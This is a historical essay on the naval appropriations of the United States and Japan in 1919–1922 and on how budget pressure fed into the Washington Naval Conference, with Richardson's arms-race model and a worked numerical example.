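According to The Press' *Fighting Fleets* (1921), the committee expected construction to continue at the previous year's rate. Most of the saving would come from cutting the number of sailors. The exact numbers differ between the cables, but both The Press and the Otago Daily Times' *Naval Armaments* (1921) report a cut of about 50,000 men.

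In mid-February the House had its clearest chance to make the 1916 programme conditional on talks. An amendment from a Representative Brooks of Illinois would have withheld all money for the ships until Harding called a disarmament conference. The House rejected the amendment, according to the Otago Daily Times, and passed the bill with the construction money intact.

When the bill reached the Senate, Borah offered his conference proposal as an amendment, according to Papers Past's *Limitation of Armaments*. His version asked for a conference but did not withhold money until one met. The bill lapsed when Congress expired on 4 March 1921, the day Harding took office, because the Senate had not passed it. The new Congress had to start again with less than four months before the existing year's money ran out.

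### The second attempt

The House passed a new bill, H.R. 4803, in late April, and the Senate received it on the 29th, according to the Congressional Record. Republicans now controlled the presidency and both houses, but Harding did not want Borah to decide when the president should negotiate. On 4 May, the Senate Naval Committee rejected Borah's proposal, as Harding wished. The committee assured the White House that disarmament legislation would not embarrass the president, according to JFK+50's *President Will Not Be Embarrassed by the House* (2021), from a blog that summarises newspapers of the period.

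Borah and William King, a Democrat from Utah, responded by holding up the bill. By 16 May the Senate had not voted on any provision, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Obstruction in Senate*. The delay gave a small group of senators considerable influence because the administration needed a naval bill before the new fiscal year began on 1 July.

The Senate then voted 45 to 23 on 24 May to pay for more sailors than the House had allowed. JFK+50's *Senate Test Vote Assures a "Great Navy"* (2021) puts the increase at 20,000. The next day the Senate adopted Borah's amendment, which called for talks to limit the navy, unanimously and without debate. The Taranaki Daily News' *Disarmament* (1921) reported that this was because the administration had dropped its opposition.

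Senators who wanted a large navy could support the amendment because it did not stop work on any American ship. Hansard for 30 May records that an MP asked Lloyd George whether no part of Borah's proposal referred to ships already under construction, and that he replied, "That is so." The British government would have been unwise to read the unanimous vote as an American decision to stop building.

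Harding had given way only in the Senate. On 27 May Frank Mondell, the Republican leader in the House, said after meeting the president that Harding still opposed the amendment, according to JFK+50's *President Harding Opposed to Borah Proposal* (2021). On 6 June the House Foreign Affairs Committee produced a substitute that supported the "declared purpose of President Harding" to call a conference on armaments, as Utah Digital Newspapers' *Joint Resolution Reported to House Displaces Borah Amendment* reported. Every Republican on the committee voted for it, while the Democrats opposed it or took no side. Both parties could support a conference by this time, but Republican leaders wanted Harding to get the credit.

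Negotiators from the two houses also had to settle the size of the bill. On 16 June the senators walked out, according to *United States Navy* (Star, Christchurch, 1921). Harding ended the dispute over the conference with a letter to Mondell, saying he cared more about "the favourable attitude of Congress" than about the exact wording. The House then accepted Borah's amendment by 330 votes to 4, according to Papers Past.

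| Date in 1921 | Vote on H.R. 4803 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Senate test vote on more sailors | 45–23 for |
| 25 May | Senate vote on Borah's amendment | Unanimous |
| Late June | House vote on Borah's amendment | 330–4 for |
| 29 June | House vote on a Bureau of Aeronautics in the navy | 201–123 for |
| 6 July | Senate vote on the compromise between the two houses | 43–7 for |
| 8 July | House vote on a Senate rule for contracts with government plants | 54–252 against |

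The last of these votes was about how the navy should treat contracts with government-owned factories and yards, not about disarmament. When the bill became law on 12 July, Harding had already sent out his first invitations. As president he could open negotiations without the authority that Borah's amendment gave him. The amendment mattered because it showed him that almost every member of Congress would support a conference, and because opposing the amendment any longer would have made him look less interested in peace than his own party.

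### Taxes, waste and peace

Opponents of the programme objected mainly to the taxes needed to fund it. In September 1921, in an article reproduced by Teaching American History, Borah wrote that other government savings would do little for taxpayers "unless we also cut most savagely the expenditures for armaments". He accused Britain, Japan and the United States of building "with mad speed" and of raising taxes to a level nobody had imagined in peacetime. He also refused to wait for the powers to settle their political disputes, because he thought the process could go on indefinitely while the bills mounted.

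This argument was stronger for military spending as a whole than for the new ships. The construction budget of about $90 million for fiscal 1922 was less than 3 per cent of federal spending that year, and interest on the debt cost about eleven times as much. Stopping the ships would have made little immediate difference to most taxpayers, but it would have saved more over time because the navy would also have avoided their running costs.

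The slump made even modest sums harder to defend. On 29 June, the day of the House vote on naval aviation, Senator William Harris of Georgia presented his state legislature's appeal to help farmers who could not pay their debts. According to the Congressional Record's *Proceedings and Debates of the Sixty-Seventh Congress* (1921), he wanted the Treasury to lend $200 million to the federal banks that gave farmers mortgages. This was more than twice the year's money for new warships. Harris also presented a petition from a church in Macon for a disarmament conference, part of a much larger campaign by churches and women's groups.

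Borah also accused the navy of waste. He told the Senate that the navy wanted 20,000 more men than the British navy, although Britain had possessions all over the world to protect. The Harvard Crimson argued in an editorial that before Congress gave Daniels the money, he would have to explain why the country needed such preparations when the war was over and its only two naval rivals had said they were willing to disarm.

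The navy's supporters answered that no agreement yet existed. Daniels warned that it was dangerous to stay outside the League without a powerful fleet. Buckley also describes a widespread distrust of the British among Americans, who believed that Britain always came out ahead in negotiations and that the United States needed at least an equal navy to be treated as an equal. Most of them thought war with Britain unlikely, but they did not think the same of war with Japan. Naval officers worried about Japan's advance in China and about the islands between Hawaii and the Philippines that it had taken from Germany.

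Economy was also an argument for finishing the ships, because the government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them and interrupted work cost more than steady work. In June 1922 Senator Miles Poindexter of Washington used the second point to defend the ships that survived the treaty. According to the Congressional Record, he said it would be "extravagant" to close the yards, break up their workforce and start again later. His point held only for ships that the country would eventually finish. Congress could not recover the money already spent on the others, but it could save the remaining cost by cancelling them.

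### Was the United States exhausted?

The word "exhaustion" does not fit the American accounts for these years, because it suggests that a government has run out of means to pay. The table gives the approximate total of each year's naval appropriation act, excluding supplementary grants, beside the federal surplus that the U.S. Treasury Department reported for that year.

| Fiscal year, ending 30 June | Naval appropriation act | Federal surplus |
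|---|---|---|
| 1919 | $1,570 million | None, because of war spending |
| 1920 | $616 million | $563 million |
| 1921 | $433 million | $1,116 million |
| 1922 | $410 million | $908 million |
| 1923 | Just under $300 million | $317 million |

The surplus is the amount by which ordinary receipts exceeded ordinary spending, excluding borrowing and debt repayment. The Treasury counted money as spent once a department had access to it, so the figures do not exactly match the cash the government paid out, but they are accurate enough for this comparison. In fiscal 1922 the surplus was more than twice the cost of the entire navy. It would also have covered the higher estimate of $660 million for finishing all 15 capital ships, with almost $250 million left over.

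The surplus came largely from high wartime taxes, which voters wanted Congress to cut, and the Treasury was using it to pay down the war debt. Receipts were also falling, from $6.7 billion in fiscal 1920 to $4.0 billion in 1923. A member of Congress who put lower taxes and a smaller debt first could reasonably say that the country had nothing left for battleships. But the United States could choose between battleships, tax cuts and faster debt repayment, whereas Britain had to find cuts to keep its budget in balance.

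British ministers understood that the United States had greater resources. In December 1920 Lloyd George warned his colleagues about those resources and spoke of "a growing and intensely virile population", according to The National Interest. Buckley notes that many Americans drew the same conclusion and doubted that either Britain or Japan could pay for its naval programme soon.

He also finds serious doubts within the Harding administration about whether Congress would pay to finish the ships, let alone maintain them and fund the smaller vessels that had to accompany them. In his view, the public wanted tax relief more than it wanted to prevent war. The votes of 1921 support him only in part. Congress refused much of the Navy Department's request and cut the number of sailors, but both versions of the bill provided money for the capital ships, and the House rejected the one proposal to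 withhold that money until a conference met. The administration's doubts about the next several years were sensible, since the programme needed a new majority every year, but Congress had not abandoned the ships when Hughes offered to scrap them.

### Harding's plan

As a senator, Harding had joined the calls for a fleet "second to none", and as president he continued to praise sea power. A 1921 editorial, reprinted in Endless Chain's *Plus ça change*, mocked his speech to naval officers at a fleet review at Hampton Roads, Virginia. During the 1920 campaign he had suggested that a loose association of nations might meet occasionally to discuss common problems, without committing its members to act. He thought disarmament would be a good first subject. A conference would therefore let him keep a campaign promise and show that Republicans had an alternative to the League.

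Buckley sets out five courses open to the administration in 1921. The list is his own reconstruction, but it explains why a treaty appealed to a president who liked large navies.

| Course | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Finish the programme, fortify the Pacific islands and match every rival | Congress and the public would not support the cost, and it might lead to war |
| Finish the capital ships but add no smaller craft or bases | Britain would probably keep building, and there was little sign of public support |
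| Stop building without a treaty | Britain and Japan could build as they wished |
| Finish some of the ships and join the Anglo-Japanese alliance | The Senate would resist it as it had resisted the League |
| Give up the ships in return for an end to the British and Japanese programmes and to the alliance | All three governments had to agree |

Buckley estimates that if all three countries had completed their plans, the ratio of American, British and Japanese capital-ship tonnage would have been about 10 to 11 to 9 in 1928. The United States would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars and still not had the largest fleet, and Japan's fleet would have been nearly as large as the American one. Under Hughes's ratio, the United States could expect a better position for much less money.

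Critics later in the 1920s complained that the United States had given up too much. Buckley accepts that it might have bargained from greater strength by completing the ships first and holding the conference in about 1926, but he thinks hardly anyone in 1921 would have supported building an expensive fleet in order to scrap it. The unfinished ships were also useful in the negotiations because they were far enough along to worry the other powers, and most were still at an early enough stage that stopping work would save a good deal of money.

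Harding prepared for the possibility that the conference would fail. The U.S. Naval Institute quotes him telling Hughes that the Americans would talk "sweetly and patiently" at first. If the others would not agree, "then we'll say 'God damn you, it's a race!'" He told Edwin Denby, his Secretary of the Navy, that he wanted a proposal "sufficiently drastic" to convince the country that he was sincere. If any European power refused it, Congress would be more likely to support him.

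Hughes's proposal to scrap nearly all the new American fleet offered Harding a way around the difficulty with appropriations. In the spring of 1921, members of Congress could object to the ships because nobody had asked Britain and Japan to stop building. If another power had refused the American offer, that objection would have disappeared and the president could have blamed foreigners for the cost. A modest offer would have been less useful because a foreign refusal could have looked reasonable. The proposal was therefore so large partly because Harding needed to persuade Congress.

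He could not be certain the plan would work. A foreign refusal might have angered Congress enough to pay for the ships, but it would not have reduced taxes or raised farm prices, and members would have had to keep voting the money for years after the anger faded. The other governments knew of these divisions from American newspapers. But neither could safely assume that Congress would refuse the money, since it had just funded another year of construction.

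The Senate would have to approve any treaty, and Harding took more care to involve it than Wilson, who had taken no senators to Paris in 1919. Harding chose Lodge, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, and Oscar Underwood, the leader of the Senate's Democratic minority, as delegates alongside Hughes and the former Secretary of State Elihu Root.

### The first naval bill after the treaty

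Congress was much less interested in paying for ships once the treaty had been signed. The House bill for fiscal 1923 contained no new money for construction, even for ships the treaty allowed, and only renewed what was left from the year before. According to the Congressional Record, Poindexter told the Senate in June 1922 that $44,385,000 would remain unspent on 1 July, almost half of the $90-odd million Congress had provided for fiscal 1922.

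The Senate committee proposed another $10 million for battleships, 10 scout cruisers, 42 submarines and several other vessels. It also asked for about $6.5 million for naval aviation, because the House had provided nothing for new aircraft. The House committee had wanted to reduce the navy to 67,000 enlisted men, and the number rose to 86,000 only after a long debate. A year earlier, the Senate had voted for tens of thousands more.

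These votes give some support to the administration's earlier doubts, though they cannot show what Congress would have done if the conference had failed. By June 1922 Britain and Japan had promised to stop building, so Congress could cut the navy without letting it fall behind either. The American fleet was now short of cruisers and other smaller ships, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Buckley finds that for much of the decade Congress refused to pay for even the navy that the treaty permitted.

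## Japan's eight-eight fleet and the limits of its budget

The United States could have finished its ships out of a budget surplus, but Japan was building from a much smaller economy. Ono's (小野) *第1次大戦・シベリア出兵の戦費と大正期の軍事支出*, a study of Japan's war costs and military budgets, puts American output in 1921 at nearly ten times Japan's. By its figures, Japan spent about 3.3 per cent of a year's output on its navy, while Britain spent 1.4 per cent and the United States less than 1 per cent. Even so, the Diet approved the whole eight-eight fleet in the summer of 1920, a few months after the post-war crash. Sixteen months later, with the Washington Conference in session, the government cut the navy's next budget by about a fifth.

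### From the 1907 policy to the vote of 1920

The plan dated from the Imperial National Defence Policy of 1907, which set minimum strengths for both services. *第1次大戦と積極財政*, part of the Ministry of Finance's official history of Japan's finances, gives these as 25 divisions for the army and eight battleships and eight cruisers for the navy. Japan had just fought Russia on borrowed money, and for years neither service reached its minimum.

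In 1910, according to Hirano (平野) in *第二次桂内閣における海軍拡張計画*, the Naval General Staff, which planned operations, wanted a large number of the newest battleships quickly. In May the navy sent the prime minister, Katsura Taro, a plan costing more than ¥400 million. Katsura was trying to hold spending down, and he pressed the navy minister, Saito Makoto, who agreed to include some of the new ships in the existing programme. For the rest, Saito accepted a cabinet promise to build them later, with no sum or timetable attached. A former navy minister attacked him for giving way, and the chief of the naval staff went to argue with Katsura in person, but Saito kept to the agreement.

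Later governments funded the fleet in stages. The naval programme in force from 1911 provided about ¥430 million up to 1916. The cabinet that took office in 1914 budgeted for part of an "eight-four" fleet, with eight battleships and four battle cruisers. Its successor under Terauchi Masatake moved to an "eight-six" fleet in the budget for 1918–19. That plan covered 170 vessels of all kinds, at a cost of more than ¥900 million between 1913 and 1923.

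According to the Ministry of Finance, Japanese governments had resisted the army and navy's spending demands since before 1912, chiefly to protect the country's reserves of gold and foreign currency. Wartime exports filled those reserves and removed that constraint. Hara Takashi's cabinet then added more than ¥1 billion in naval spending, spread over several years, to complete the eight-eight fleet. It also promised the army about ¥500 million.

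Hara needed new taxes to pay for this. His government proposed them in January 1920, during the boom, but the bills lapsed when the Diet was dissolved. By the time it tried again in July, the crash had come and members objected much more strongly. The House of Peers insisted on changes, but the Diet raised the income and liquor taxes from August. The government expected them to bring in only ¥23 million in the first year, instead of the ¥57 million originally planned, and about ¥135 million in a full year. It made up the difference by suspending ¥30 million a year of debt repayment until 1924.

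### Two new ships every year

The eight-year age limit committed Japan to building two new ships a year. In July 1920 the navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, told a Diet committee that Japan could build two capital ships a year, according to the Marlborough Express's *Japanese Navy* (1920). The yards would therefore have had to work at full capacity for as long as the policy lasted to keep the fleet up to date.

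The programme was due to finish in 1927. The *Nagato*, the first of the new ships, entered service in 1920 and would have reached the age limit in 1928. Since a capital ship took about three years to build, the navy would have had to order her replacement before it had received the last of the original sixteen. A big enough advance in design could also make ships due for replacement sooner. Old Tokyo, a history site, recounts that the *Nagato* was so superior to ships only five years older that the planners restarted the count with her as number one. They began to write off the older battleships, and a navy that had been approaching its target was back to a "four-four" fleet.

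Published costs for the programme vary widely, partly because they cover different things.

| Source and date | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Press report, November 1919 | Eight capital ships, 20 light cruisers, 80 destroyers and 70 submarines | £168 million, or about ¥1.7 billion |
| Kato to the Diet committee, July 1920 | Eight capital ships, 12 cruisers, small craft, torpedo equipment and oil tankers | ¥680 million |
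| Directory entry on the 1920–21 budget | "Extraordinary" naval spending up to 1927 | ¥863 million |
| Ministry of Finance history | New naval spending over several years | More than ¥1 billion |

The first figure comes from Papers Past's *Japan's Navy*, which relied on a correspondent in Honolulu, and the third from the Directory and Chronicle's *Japan* (1921). Kato's figure is the most useful for estimating the price of a ship, because he gave it to the committee considering the money. If the eight capital ships had taken the whole ¥680 million, they would have cost ¥85 million each, so the true price must have been lower. The *Hood* had cost Britain about £6 million, or ¥60 million at ten yen to the pound. At that price, two ships a year would have cost Japan ¥120 million, compared with the ¥85 million its entire navy spent in 1915.

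Running costs are harder to establish. Japanese budgets separated "ordinary" spending, which recurred every year, from "extraordinary" spending on projects such as new ships. A Papers Past report of July 1922 gives the navy's ordinary estimate as ¥117 million. By then the treaty had reduced Japan to ten capital ships and the navy was discharging about 14,000 officers and men, so the full eight-eight fleet would have cost more to run. Kato knew that his department had not provided for this and, as Ono notes, admitted that there was no prospect of paying for the bases, fuel and other support the new ships would require.

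### A third of the budget or half of it

In 1914 the army and navy together spent about ¥169 million, or 26 per cent of the government's general account, the main state budget. The National Interest gives the navy's spending in 1915 as ¥84,974,783, a little under 15 per cent of the account. The navy's spending overtook the army's in 1916, and the gap widened as work began on the new ships. By 1919 the army was spending more than ¥200 million a year, and the navy was spending even more.

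The next table shows what the two services actually spent in the four years after that, based on the settled accounts in *戦前期主要統計*, a collection of pre-war statistics from Japan's Ministry of Finance. Ono supplies the number of eight-eight ships under construction for at least six months of each year.

| Year from April | Navy (¥ million) | Army (¥ million) | All spending (¥ million) | Navy's share | Both services' share | Eight-eight ships being built |
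|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 403 | 247 | 1,360 | 30% | 48% | 4 |
| 1921 | 484 | 247 | 1,490 | 32% | 49% | 5 |
| 1922 | 374 | 231 | 1,430 | 26% | 42% | 1 |
| 1923 | 275 | 224 | 1,521 | 18% | 33% | 2, as aircraft carriers |

The National Interest reports that the navy's budget reached ¥483,590,000 in 1921, almost a third of the national total. This is the settled figure for actual spending. Newspapers of the time correctly reported that half of Japan's revenue went on armaments, but they were counting both services and using estimates. In December 1920 the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, asked for ¥498 million for the navy and ¥253 million for the army for the coming year, according to the Evening Star (1920). The navy spent about ¥14 million less than he had requested.

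Contemporary comparisons are less reliable than the totals. Papers Past's *Japan's Armaments*, a cable of August 1920, puts armaments at only 13 per cent of revenue in 1913. Ono's figure for that year is about 30 per cent of spending, so the services' share had grown by much less than the cable's readers would have thought. In March 1921 a Japanese business leader, Muto, complained that the United States would spend a tenth of its national income on armaments that year and Japan half. He must have meant government revenue, since Japan's armed forces cost about 6 per cent of national income. Even as a share of revenue, his American figure was too low.

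According to a British intelligence summary of March 1921, reproduced in *Japanese naval budget 1921-1922 according to the Weekly Intelligence Summary* (2024), the navy had spent more than the Diet allowed for 1920–21 and was asking for supplementary grants. The sums in the summary do not add up, and the settled accounts make a general overspend unlikely, since the navy spent ¥403 million against an original estimate of about ¥446 million implied by Takahashi's figures. It had probably overspent on some items and underspent on others.

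These shares exclude the cost of the Siberian expedition, which the government paid for through a separate war account. When Ono adds that account, the armed forces' share of state spending in 1921 rises to about 55 per cent.

### Why the money ran short

Japan's budget went from a healthy surplus to a deficit in one year. The published revenue totals don't show this because each one includes money left over from the year before. The next table leaves out those balances and the government's borrowing.

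| Year from April | New receipts (¥ million) | Spending (¥ million) | Difference (¥ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 1,327 | 1,172 | +155 |
| 1920 | 1,289 | 1,360 | −71 |
| 1921 | 1,372 | 1,490 | −118 |
| 1922 | 1,485 | 1,430 | +55 |

The end of the boom explains part of the change. Tax revenue fell from ¥835 million in 1919–20 to ¥731 million in 1920–21, even though the new taxes were in force for most of the second year. Inflation had meanwhile raised the government's costs, and the Ministry of Finance calculates that it accounted for about a fifth of all spending in both years.

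Hara also spent money on the railways, ports, telephones and schools that his party had long campaigned for. The government paid for most of the railway and telephone work by borrowing, and it began to borrow for things that taxes had previously covered, including new high schools and colonial prisons. In the general account, however, these projects cost much less than the navy. The education ministry spent ¥51 million in 1921–22, about a tenth as much as the navy. Total spending rose by ¥130 million that year, and the navy accounted for ¥80 million of the increase.

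The Siberian expedition was a large expense, but it was spread over several years. Ono attributes about ¥704 million of the war account to it, mostly for the army, from 1918 until the account closed in 1925, or roughly ¥100 million a year. It competed with the fleet mainly for lenders, since the government was selling bonds to pay for the troops when it also needed to borrow for railways. Ono does not think the expedition was a heavy burden. He argues that the eight-eight programme drove up Japan's budget at the start of the 1920s, and the accounts support him.

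Falling reserves were more a warning than an immediate limit. The government and the central bank held about ¥350 million in gold and foreign money when the war began and ¥2,179 million at the end of 1920. Imports had exceeded exports since 1919, and after 1920 the reserves began to shrink. They were still far above the pre-war level, but a finance minister could see that the old reason for resisting the armed services' spending demands was returning. The National Interest adds that the government was by then hoping for loans from Wall Street.

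Japan still had money in 1921. It began that financial year with ¥641 million left over from the previous one, more than the navy's whole budget, though it had presumably committed some of this to unfinished work. It could have covered a deficit of ¥118 million for a few years, but not easily one that grew every year with the naval programme.

### Who could refuse the navy

The Diet could reject military spending requests but seldom did. According to 1914-1918-online, it approved every additional request for the war account, including an eleventh, for nearly ¥76 million, in 1922. The services could spend this money largely as they chose. In March 1921 both houses passed, without a formal vote, a budget that gave half the revenue to armaments. The Auckland Star's *Japan's Big Fleet* (1921) reports that they attached a resolution warning that public discipline was deteriorating because people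 found it harder to make a living. They did not propose spending less on the fleet.

Some businessmen were more outspoken. Muto, who led a trade association, warned in the same week that Japan would make an enemy of the whole world if it kept expanding its navy, according to Papers Past's *Naval Policy*. He thought the United States would never start an aggressive war, so he saw no need for the ships.

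The navy minister was a serving admiral, and the prime minister could overrule the navy only with his help, as Katsura had done in 1910. In Goldstein and Maurer, the historian Asada Sadao writes that Hara sent Kato to Washington because he believed nobody else could restrain the navy's demands, and that civilian delegates could not have done so. Asada calls this civilian control by proxy. It depended on Kato's standing in the navy, and he seems to have found it unsatisfactory, because during the conference he began to consider letting civilians serve as navy minister.

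Kato was an unlikely person to rely on for savings, since he was the architect of the eight-eight fleet. But he had early doubts that Japan could win a building race. In February 1919, more than a year before the Diet approved the full fleet, he told the Diet's budget subcommittee that if Japan tried to compete with the United States, "we are simply not up to it". He still asked for the ships, and in July 1920 he told the Diet that the navy had based its plans on Japan's geography, though it had also considered how many ships other powers could send against Japan.

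Kato made the same argument in public the following March, calling it preposterous to say that Japan was competing with the Americans. He said the fleet was for emergencies in the Far East, and its size was "not necessarily irreducible" if the powers could agree on a general reduction. Asada describes the eight-eight plan as Japan's attempt to cope with the American programme. This account fits the navy's war plans better, and Kato had diplomatic reasons to deny a race. Kato's statement was still useful to anyone who wanted cuts, because the minister responsible for the fleet had said it could be smaller.

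Speaking less cautiously, and perhaps in private, Kato admitted that Japan's wealth had not grown in proportion to its naval spending. "I am at my wit's end," he said, according to The National Interest. He had come to believe that modern war depended on industry and trade, and that a navy larger than the economy could support would not make Japan safer.

Many naval officers drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the navy's chief technical adviser at Washington, argued that the United States could rely on its factories to produce a fleet after a war began. A poorer country could not, so it needed a large fleet in peacetime and had to win quickly. This was a coherent reply to the argument from cost, but it left open how the poorer country would pay for the fleet. Ono points out that if all the powers had completed their plans, Japan's position relative to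 the American navy would have worsened.

### The budget for 1922–23

Japanese ministers were drafting the next budget as their delegates travelled to Washington. On 28 October 1921 *Japanese Finance*, a cable in the New Zealand Times, reported a tentative total of $800 million (about ¥1.6 billion), with 32 per cent for the navy and 18 per cent for the army. The government admitted it doubted that it could raise the money.

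After Hara's murder a week later, Takahashi, who had been finance minister since 1918, became prime minister and kept the finance post. He had raised the money for Hara's programme, including the taxes for the fleet. In December 1920 he had promised the House of Peers both frugality and the largest spending that the state could afford. Now he put frugality first. "We must be frugal where we can be frugal," he said, according to The National Interest, citing the state of the economy. He wanted to move money from the armed forces to public works and education, which he considered more productive. He also had political reasons for wanting a smaller navy, since he favoured cooperation with Britain and the United States and a more restrained policy in China.

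A note dated 13 December 1921 in the files of the Dutch naval staff gives the revised draft of Japan's defence budget for 1922–1923. *Japanese preliminary defence budget 1922-1923 reduced* (2022) reproduces the figures.

| | 1921–22 (¥ million) | Draft for 1922–23 (¥ million) | Change (¥ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | 499 | 394 | −105 |
| Army | 273 | 253 | −20 |
| Both services' share of the budget | 49% | 44% | |

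The draft budget totalled ¥1,466 million. The Japanese Ministry of Finance's *ワシントン軍縮体制及び関東大震災の財務処理*, a later part of its official history, says that Takahashi's budget was ¥110 million smaller than the previous one. If so, the army and navy cuts together were larger than the overall cut, and other departments gained slightly.

The navy had first asked for ¥479 million and lost ¥85 million of it in November. The finance minister said the cut would not affect the eight-eight programme, but the Dutch naval staff did not believe him. He could have been right only if ships were becoming much cheaper or the navy could postpone payments, and postponing payments would have made it harder to finish the programme by 1927. On 12 November Hughes proposed scrapping the battleship *Kaga* and the battle cruiser *Atago*, but the shipyards carried on as before. They launched *Kaga* on 17 November, laid the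 keel of *Atago* on 22 November and launched *Tosa* in December.

This draft is the best evidence that lack of money would have slowed the Japanese programme without a treaty. The government cut the naval estimate by 21 per cent before signing any agreement, and the navy's actual spending then fell by almost the same amount, from ¥484 million to ¥374 million. But ministers made the cut in the month the conference opened, and may have done so partly because they expected an agreement. The navy had also asked for extra money in the middle of a financial year before, and could have done so again, with a much stronger case, if the talks had failed.

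The treaty saved fairly little at first. According to the Papers Past report of July 1922, dropping parts of the building plan would save ¥38 million in the first year, but the navy would have to pay for scrapping old ships and for the work the agreement allowed. The larger saving came in 1923–24, when naval spending fell by another ¥99 million.

Takahashi told the Diet that the conference allowed Japan to reduce military spending and "have a little surplus for the future". Members who had passed the 1921 budget without a vote were now eager to cut more. In March 1922 the lower house unanimously asked the government to shorten army service to one year and four months and to cut the army's costs by ¥40 million.

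Kato succeeded Takahashi as prime minister in June 1922 and kept the navy ministry. His cabinet saved a net ¥71 million in the 1923–24 budget by cutting army and navy spending, and a further ¥65 million in the general account by cutting or postponing civilian spending. It put ¥42 million towards repaying debt again, gave ¥30 million more to compulsory schooling and nearly ¥15 million more to flood control, and planned to reduce taxes by about ¥15 million. The navy still spent more than three times as much that year as it had in 1915.

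## How three budget problems became one agreement

When Kato Tomosaburo heard of the American invitation to Washington, he said that Japan had no chance of building the eight-eight fleet and that he wanted to "scrap it when given a chance", according to Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*. As navy minister he could have proposed cancelling the ships, but Japan would then have saved money while the United States finished its new fleet. Hara had described this problem in January 1921 when he said, as Navy General Board reports, that Japan would "gladly" join an agreement to limit navies but did not intend to fall behind. British and American ministers had much the same problem.

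### Stopping together and stopping alone

The table shows the choice facing one country whose rival has to make the same choice.

| | The rival stops | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **This country stops** | Both save money and keep their relative strength | It saves money but falls behind |
| **This country builds** | It pays for ships and gains a lead | Both pay, and neither gains much |

By 1921 all three governments preferred a joint halt in warship building to a continued race. Each also thought stopping alone was worse than racing, so it would build if it expected the others to. It is less clear whether each would have stopped if it had been certain that the others would.

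The prisoner's dilemma is one common model of an arms race (Smith, 2020, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*). Each country does better by arming, whatever its rival does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had armed. Such a country would keep building after its rival stopped, because it would value the lead more than the money saved by stopping. It would also have a reason to break an agreement, so the others would need to be able to detect a violation in time to respond. A country that valued the savings more would stop as soon as it could be sure its rivals would stop too.

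Britain and Japan seem mainly to have wanted that assurance. The American aim is less clear, since the United States went on building for three years after Britain stopped. Senator Lodge wrote in his diary for 12 October 1921 that Harding felt "very strongly about having our six battle cruisers built" (quoted by John Maurer in Goldstein and Maurer). A month later Harding's delegation offered to scrap them, but Lodge had not expected Britain or Japan to accept.

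### Britain stops first

Britain had already tried cutting its naval construction alone, cancelling the three sisters of the *Hood* at the end of the war, and Lloyd George expected the Americans to show similar restraint. At the Paris peace conference in the spring of 1919, he also threatened to withhold British support for the League of Nations unless Wilson accepted a naval limit that kept Britain ahead. The two governments could not agree on the relative size of their navies.

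Lloyd George then turned to Viscount Grey, who had been Foreign Secretary when Britain entered the war. Edward House, Wilson's closest adviser, dined with Grey and Lord Haldane in London that summer. House reported in *Colonel E. M. House to President Wilson* that Haldane said the government wanted to settle three matters with the United States: naval building, Ireland and the League. Grey refused to become ambassador but would consider a special mission. He thought Britain should never build against the United States, however many ships the Americans laid down, because war between the two was inconceivable and the Americans could outbuild Britain anyway. He admitted that conservatives and naval officers disagreed, and House predicted that ministers would be less eager to send him once they read his views.

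On 13 August 1919, two days before the War Cabinet adopted the Ten Year Rule, Bonar Law told the Commons that Grey would go on a mission to the United States. According to Hansard's *Mission to United States* (1919), he said that Grey would deal especially with "questions arising out of the Peace", and he did not mention ships. In November Grey advised Lloyd George to keep the naval estimates moderate, "in the expectation that example set by us will be followed here". The American naval programme continued, and by 15 December Grey had asked to come home on leave, as Hansard records.

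Britain's naval cuts were hard to see from Washington. House told Wilson that Britain was going to finish 84 ships "of the larger class" and some 35 destroyers "because of us, and for no other reason". Very few of the 84 can have been capital ships, since Britain had stopped work on every capital ship except the *Hood*. But it was still completing many smaller vessels, and even House, who wanted good relations with Britain, took this for a build-up.

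The halt also left Britain with the world's largest fleet, so Americans who wanted equality had no reason to halt as well. And it did not affect Japan, the other country the United States was building against.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit during the First World War. His best-known model follows the armaments of two states, x and y, over time t:

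dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the first equation, dx/dt is the rate at which the first state's arms increase. The term ky is that state's reaction to its rival's arms. The term ax represents the "fatigue and expense" of keeping up its own arms, which *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* describes as an internal brake. The constant g stands for grievances or ambitions that would lead the state to arm even if its rival had no arms. The rival's equation has the same form, with l, b and h in place of k, a and g.

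Suppose the two states are identical and start with the same quantity of arms. The race comes to rest when 0 = kx − ax + g, which gives:

x = g ÷ (a − k)

This works only if a is greater than k, meaning that each state's fatigue outweighs its reaction to the other. The results below use g = 10 and k = 0.8.

| Fatigue and expense, a | a − k | Where each state's arms settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 50 |
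| 0.9 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 0 | Nowhere: arms grow at a steady rate |
| 0.7 | −0.1 | Nowhere: arms grow faster and faster |

A fall in fatigue from 1 to 0.9 doubles the level at which the arms race settles. Greater budget pressure lowers that level, but the states still arm until they reach it. To stop sooner, they have to agree to freeze their arms at current levels.

The model can also represent Grey's policy. If a = 1 and one state halves its own g to 5, its arms settle at about 36 and its rival's at about 39, instead of 50 each. Restraint by one side produces some restraint in the other, as Grey hoped. But this depends on the rival reacting mainly to that one state, and in 1919 there was a third navy. Smith notes that a race among three countries can be unstable even when any two of them alone would be stable. If three identical states each react to both of the others with k = 0.8, the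 race settles only if a exceeds 1.6. With a = 1, the three would keep arming without limit, even though any two of them alone would settle at 50.

These numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has fitted them to the navies of 1921. Richardson compared his model with military spending by the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914, which did grow exponentially. Smith points out that domestic pressures could have produced the same growth without the countries reacting to each other, and later researchers have found only limited evidence of stable equations of this kind. The model also leaves out bargaining. Richardson said it described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

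### Why Hughes's offer worked

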